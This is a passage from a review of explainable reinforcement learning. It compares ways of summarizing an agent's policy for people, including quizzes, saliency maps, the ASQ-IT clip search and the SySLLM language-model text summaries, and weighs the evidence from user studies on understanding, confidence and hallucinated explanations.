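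*PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) puts the second remedy into practice. Unlike these two methods, it asks viewers questions, in short quizzes about what a robot will do in a given state. The program keeps a list of candidate policies and asks the questions that best reveal which one the viewer has in mind. It then shows examples that should move the viewer toward the right policy, and repeats the process. Qian and colleagues report that personalization improved understanding, based on simulations and a randomized study with 30 people. The quizzes don't assume that the viewer either imitates or infers goals, but the list of candidates has to include the robot's real policy. Qian and colleagues chose quizzes partly because users often could not put their beliefs about the robot into words.

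*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) describes a similar cycle in which test answers update an estimate of the viewer's beliefs about the reward, and further examples target the gaps in those beliefs. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, built on this cycle and also sorted participants by how they reasoned. Those whose reasoning resembled IRL predicted the robots' behavior best, as in Lage and colleagues' grid. If this way of reasoning improves predictions, teaching people to look for goals might be easier than fitting every summary to its viewer. Narayan considers it an open question how best to teach people a robot's policy.

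### What counts as understanding

Most of these studies measure understanding by how well people predict an agent's actions in unseen states. Amir and colleagues list this as one of seven measures. The others are whether people can state the agent's goals, whether they can rank agents by performance, whether they can work with the agent, how well they feel they understand it, how much mental effort the summary takes, and how much computation the summary needs.

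Predictions are easy to score, but average accuracy can mislead. If a car goes straight in 95 of 100 test states, a person who always answers "straight" scores 95 percent without knowing when it turns. Amir and colleagues therefore suggest scoring important states or common ones separately. Some errors also matter more than others. In the HIV simulator, Lage and colleagues found that a simulated imitator given one summary predicted the agent's actions poorly, yet the policy it reconstructed performed nearly as well as the agent's own.

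Knowing an agent's next action does not guarantee that a person knows its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They gave 100 people explanations of single moments in the agents' play and asked which of the four goals each agent had. When the explanation described the agent's next action in words, people were right 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When it was a video of what the agent had done after a similar moment in training, they were right 53 percent of the time. Because each explanation covered only a single moment, we can infer little from these percentages about how well a full summary would do.

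People need even less detail to rank agents correctly. A viewer who sees a ghost catch the weaker Pac-Man agent may be able to pick the better one without knowing how either would act at the next corner. In Frost and colleagues' study, the kind of clip affected how well people recognized the agent's behavior but not how well they predicted its success.

Of the seven, working with an agent is closest to what a surgeon or a rescue worker needs. Amir and colleagues propose simulated joint tasks, scored on results, how much attention the agent demands, and how smoothly the partners work together. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a team can score well without any explanation, so such a test needs a control group that sees no summary. Lage, Huang and Lee, each with colleagues, tested people's predictions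 but didn't have them work with the agent afterward, so their results don't show whether someone who predicts a robot correctly on a questionnaire can also do so in time to get out of its way.

People's own sense of how well they understand an agent is the least reliable substitute for the other measures. On a five-point scale, Towers and colleagues' participants rated their understanding at 3.56 for the videos and 3.50 for the descriptions of the next action, although they were right nearly twice as often with the videos. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on a description, they were right only 21 percent of the time. Confidence tracked accuracy better with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 percent for "unconfident" answers to 60 percent for "very confident" ones. The Pac-Man participants' confidence did not track their accuracy.

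Ratings can miss real improvements too. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a 20-person study of summaries for teams of agents, in which a new method helped people answer questions about how the agents coordinated. People rated its summaries as slightly more complete, but not significantly better in any other respect. *From Actions to Words* used one task to measure which summary people preferred and another to test whether they could match a summary to a video. Gyevnar and Towers accept ratings as a measure of what people like, but object when researchers use them alone to judge an explanation successful.

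Lee and colleagues' participants rated the examples that helped with difficult predictions as requiring significantly more mental effort, and they replayed those examples slightly more often. A safety inspector might accept the extra effort, but someone choosing a vacuum cleaner might stop watching.

Computing time matters mainly when a program has to produce a new summary while the user waits, as it does after each quiz. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, the method for imitators has to update its predictions for every example it considers adding. A summary that takes less time to compute is not necessarily worse, so computing time has to be weighed against results from people.

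The seven measures do not include memory. Lage and colleagues left the summary on the screen during the test, but a driver may watch a summary on the day they buy a car and need it months later. Narayan studied retention using a technique from mathematics teaching in which students correct wrong solutions. Participants saw a robot behave incorrectly and changed its actions to match its real policy. The results suggest that correcting these examples, and explaining their own predictions aloud or in writing, helped people remember the policy for longer.

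## Presenting a summary: video, questions and text

After a program has picked the situations to show, it has to present them in a form people can use. In the 2019 article, Amir and colleagues assign this to the other two components of their framework, state representation and the interface. Their example is again the operator of search-and-rescue robots.

### What the operator sees

Rescue experts who simplify the robot's sensor readings into a description have to decide which raw states count as the same situation for the operator and how much of the earlier events to include. Peer-designed agents could help them decide. A simpler description also makes selection easier, because the program has fewer distinct states to compare.

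But the simpler description can also make the robot's behavior look arbitrary. If the robot avoids rooms where it detects gas, but the operator's map doesn't show gas, the operator would see it enter one room and avoid another that looks identical. To prevent this, designers need to know what information the agent relies on as well as what people care about.

Amir and colleagues expect video to work best for physical agents such as cars and home robots. For an agent that gives investment advice, they suggest text, or plots of financial trends with the agent's actions listed alongside. They also want operators to be able to explore the agents' behavior themselves, for example by asking for the clips that best distinguish two robots, describing a rescue scenario and asking what a robot would do, or extending a clip to see what happens next. Because this can be tedious, they say the system should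 guide the exploration and let people ask questions in their own language instead of setting technical parameters. Designers could then learn from the questions what the automatic summaries lacked.

Amir's CONVEY project, which the European Research Council funded through its 2022 call for starting grants, has similar aims. According to its page in CORDIS, the EU's research database (*Helping humans understand AI agent behaviour*), CONVEY will tailor information to users' needs and characteristics and build interfaces for exploring what agents can do. It also extends the work from single agents to teams.

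### Showing what the agent attends to

The founding papers suggested attaching local explanations to the situations in a summary. Huber, Weitz and colleagues did this in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (first published in 2021), using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced an agent's decision.

The researchers trained three Pac-Man agents. One learned from the normal game score, another received rewards only for eating power pills, and the third lost points whenever a ghost caught it. They assigned 133 people to four groups. Two groups saw clips of likely situations, and two saw clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects for importance and variety. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps overlaid in green on the video. Participants described each agent's strategy, picked the objects that mattered most to it, and chose which of two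 agents should play on their behalf.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Correct choices between agents | Score for picking key objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely situations | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Likely situations | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the object scores with and without maps, and improved choices between agents without maps. Adding maps made no significant difference to either measure. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps described the agents' strategies somewhat more accurately than people who saw them without maps, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088).

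Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. One did not know whether to prefer an AI that "'looked' around more at the board" or one that focused on a small area. Huber and colleagues point out that highlighting part of a photograph only has to show which object determined the label. In a game, the highlighting keeps moving, and viewers also have to work out how the highlighted area affects what the agent does over time. Other local explanations might avoid these problems, so the result is stronger evidence against saliency maps in video than against combining the two kinds of explanation.

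### Letting people ask for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets people request clips of particular behavior. In early trials, participants typed requests in their own words, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log." A program cannot search for this without knowing how long the frog should wait. CORDIS's *Conveying Agent Behavior to People* lists the 2024 journal version of *ASQ-IT* among CONVEY's publications.

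The final version uses drop-down menus. Users specify how a clip should start and end, and can add something that must change or stay the same in between. The menus for a highway simulation allow 30,000 different requests. The program translates each one into temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. Suppose a user wants the car to start in lane 1 behind another car, and to stay behind a car until it reaches lane 4. The request becomes:

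(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

Here ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame", and U means "until". The program reads through a library of recordings until it finds a frame where a match ends, then reads backward to find where the match starts. It reads each recording at most twice, and a search took about 0.2 seconds on average.

ASQ-IT does not need access to the agent's reward function or the workings of its policy. However, an expert must define terms such as "behind", and these definitions limit what people can ask. Participants wanted to specify the car's speed and its distance from other cars, but the menus did not include these options. Users also cannot retrieve a situation that never came up in the recordings.

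Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people could use the menus. They recruited 40 people and excluded two who finished implausibly fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions in which they matched requests with clips or written descriptions. They were right about 90 percent of the time on four of the questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

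In the second study, 13 graduate students debugged a faulty car. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to collide with other cars. Participants watched two clips of the fault and guessed what triggered it. Eight then checked their guesses with ASQ-IT, while the other five browsed up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. An answer that gave the exact trigger earned the maximum of 3 points.

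The average score rose from 1.0 to 1.88 in the ASQ-IT group and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 in the HIGHLIGHTS group. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users identified the exact trigger in their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. But the groups were tiny and started from different levels, and the scoring exaggerates the HIGHLIGHTS group's fall. Participants could initially earn 2 points by listing the right trigger among several guesses, but their final answer had to be a single guess, worth 0, 1 or 3 points. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had started with 2 points.

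The participants' methods are better evidence for ASQ-IT than their scores. One ASQ-IT user suspected that the trigger was the combination of lane 2 and a car below, so they searched for both together and then for each separately. The HIGHLIGHTS users could not run such tests. One said that even a hundred videos wouldn't help "because I need to refute." But the task favored ASQ-IT, because both parts of the trigger were on its menus. If the trigger had been the car's speed, users could not have searched for it.

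ASQ-IT can also mislead people because it returns only clips that match the request. One participant asked for clips that ended in lane 1, hoping to see whether the car would crash on the way. The experimenter had to explain that the system would not show failed attempts. Without that explanation, a user might have concluded that the car always reached lane 1.

Amitai and colleagues suggest that people start with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then use ASQ-IT to look into particular behavior, much as the 2019 article proposed.

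### Turning behavior into text

With both systems, viewers have to find the patterns in the clips themselves. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, gave this task to a language model. They released a first version in March 2025, and the final version, *From Actions to Words*, followed at the AAMAS conference in May 2026 with two more authors. The method produces a textual summary, a description of the agent's recurring behavior, in three steps:

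1. **Captioning.** The program records the agent and turns each observation and action into words. For example, a caption might mention a locked door ahead and a key to the left, followed by the action "move forward". In the experiments, hand-written rules produced the captions. The program stores them in order, along with the rewards and the number of the episode.
2. **Summarizing in stages.** The language model receives the captions with a description of the task and instructions to summarize the agent's policy. If the captions are too long for the model, the program divides them into parts, has the model summarize each part, and then has it summarize the summaries. It repeats this until everything fits.
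3. **Choosing a candidate.** The model writes several summaries, and another model converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program averages the vectors and ranks the summaries by their distance from the average. It picks the one in the middle of the ranking, which was the fifth closest of ten in the March version.

With φ(Tᵢ) as the vector for candidate Tᵢ and K as the number of candidates, the average c and the distance dᵢ are:

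c = (φ(T₁) + … + φ(T_K)) ÷ K  and  dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

Admoni and colleagues chose the middle because summaries near the average tend to be general, while those farther from it contain more detail about particular situations.

The rules may leave something out of the captions, and a rare but dangerous event could disappear when the model summarizes summaries. The last step compares the candidates with one another, not with the recordings, so it will not remove an error that most of them share.

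### How well the text matches expert opinion

The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to summarize nine agents. Seven performed small grid tasks, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. The other two played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Graduate students with RL experience then wrote their own summaries of eight agents after watching a two-minute video of each, with three students per agent.

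Recall was the share of the experts' points that the generated text covered, and precision was the share of the text's points that the experts accepted. Partial matches counted as half. In the final version, mean recall was 0.840 and mean precision 0.839. *From Actions to Words* describes the scores as "consistently above 0.8", but some of the scores it reports are lower. Recall was 0.687 for the agent that had learned to unlock the door efficiently. For an agent that had to avoid moving obstacles, recall was 0.739 and precision 0.769.

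The experts did not always notice the same things. Recall for the door-unlocking agent was 0.5 against one expert's summary and 0.917 against another's. Precision was easier to achieve than recall, because the experts only had to say whether they agreed with points they had not come up with themselves.

One of the Crafter agents picked its actions at random. Its summary had the highest precision, 0.929, yet none of the points that *From Actions to Words* reproduces from it mentions randomness. They describe a "poor survival strategy" and, oddly, "predictable behavior". The experts' agreement is therefore evidence that the text matched what they saw on the screen, but such a text can still miss how the agent chooses its actions. The summary of a random agent in the door task came closer to describing this randomness, with the phrase "unstructured behavior".

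### Why people preferred text

The researchers also compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people. Participants watched two minutes of an agent's behavior, then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on all eight scales, and 75.5 percent preferred it. Their average preference was 5.97 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored text.

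In another task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three short videos of different agents. They did this for the efficient agent, the random agent and a short-sighted agent that could see only nearby squares. Both groups did better than guessing, but they did not differ significantly for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39 in the March version). The final version also reports no significant differences.

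These results do not show that text and video work equally well. Each group had only about half the participants, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so one format did slightly better for two agents and the other for the third. The task may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, since even a rough summary could help someone tell a random agent from an efficient one.

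The ratings are strong evidence that participants preferred text, but participants gave them just after watching the agent. They may have welcomed a description of what they had seen more than additional video. People who read a summary instead of watching the agent would not have that experience to help them understand the text or notice its mistakes. Neither task asked participants to predict what an agent would do in a new situation, which is what a driver or rescue operator needs a summary to help with.

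For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers than those who watched the video (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate. This is a reason to be careful with text, because readers may trust it more than their understanding justifies.

### When fluent text is wrong

A clip from a recording at least shows something the agent did, but a language model can write a convincing sentence about something that never happened. The summary of one grid agent included the sentence "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." All three experts rejected it, and Admoni and colleagues call it a possible hallucination. It probably is one, but the experts might have rejected it even if it were true, because it describes the agent's attention, which a video of its movements cannot show.

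Some participants took the text as an account of the agent's reasons. One praised it for explaining why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. Another said it had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. But the agents were either trained neural networks or chose actions at random, and nobody had written such a rule into them. The language model's text was based only on captions of what the agent saw and did. These could show that the agent often turned right, but any reason the text gave for this was a guess.

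In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, a summary of doctoral research, Admoni (2026) acknowledges that fluent explanations may give people "a false sense of understanding". Admoni responds by measuring whether explanations are faithful and training models to make them more faithful. In a 2025 paper, *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations*, Admoni, Amir and two co-authors compared the input features that drove a language model's decision with those that mattered in its explanation. If a model rejected a loan mainly because of the applicant's income but its explanation emphasized their age, the two sets of features would not match.

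Admoni reports that this match had little to do with how accurately a model performed its task. Training a model to prefer more faithful explanations improved the match without making it worse at the task. This is encouraging, but it doesn't yet answer the objection to textual summaries, because the language model in the 2025 work explained its own decisions, while in SySLLM it describes a different agent. To apply the same test to SySLLM, researchers would have to find out what drove that agent's actions and compare this with the text.

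Admoni and colleagues also suggest accompanying each pattern in the text with clips that demonstrate it. Readers could then check the text against actual behavior, although clips chosen to illustrate a pattern will tend to confirm it. Searching for exceptions would be a harder test. To check a claim that an agent always turns right at a wall, for example, readers could use a system like ASQ-IT to look for clips in which it turns left.

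### Teams of agents

The 2019 article left open how to summarize the strategy of a team. In a decentralized team, each agent decides for itself based on what it can observe. A clip of one rescue robot waiting at a door may not reveal that it is waiting for another robot to clear the corridor, so a summary has to show how the agents' actions depend on each other.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a small 2025 study, suggests that summaries can do this. Its participants gave better answers about coordination, though answering questions about a team is easier than working alongside one.

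### Agents without Q-values

HIGHLIGHTS needs an agent's Q-values to rank situations. SySLLM and ASQ-IT use recorded behavior, so they also work for agents that do not provide Q-values. This means they may catch dangers that an agent has not learned about. If a robot vacuum falls down the stairs in a recording, the captions can mention the fall even if the vacuum's Q-values did not reflect the danger. The summary will include the fall only if the recording contains it and the language model selects it.

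The same approach could in principle suit agents that are language models, since their records are often mostly text. Admoni and colleagues note that captioning is simpler in environments that already use language, such as text-based games. But they tested the method only on grid-task and Crafter agents, so it is unknown how well it would summarize a language-model agent. Such an agent's records may also include its explanations of what it did. According to Admoni, earlier research found that the features language models emphasize in their explanations often differ from those that drive their decisions. A summary that repeated these explanations unchecked would pass such errors on to the reader.
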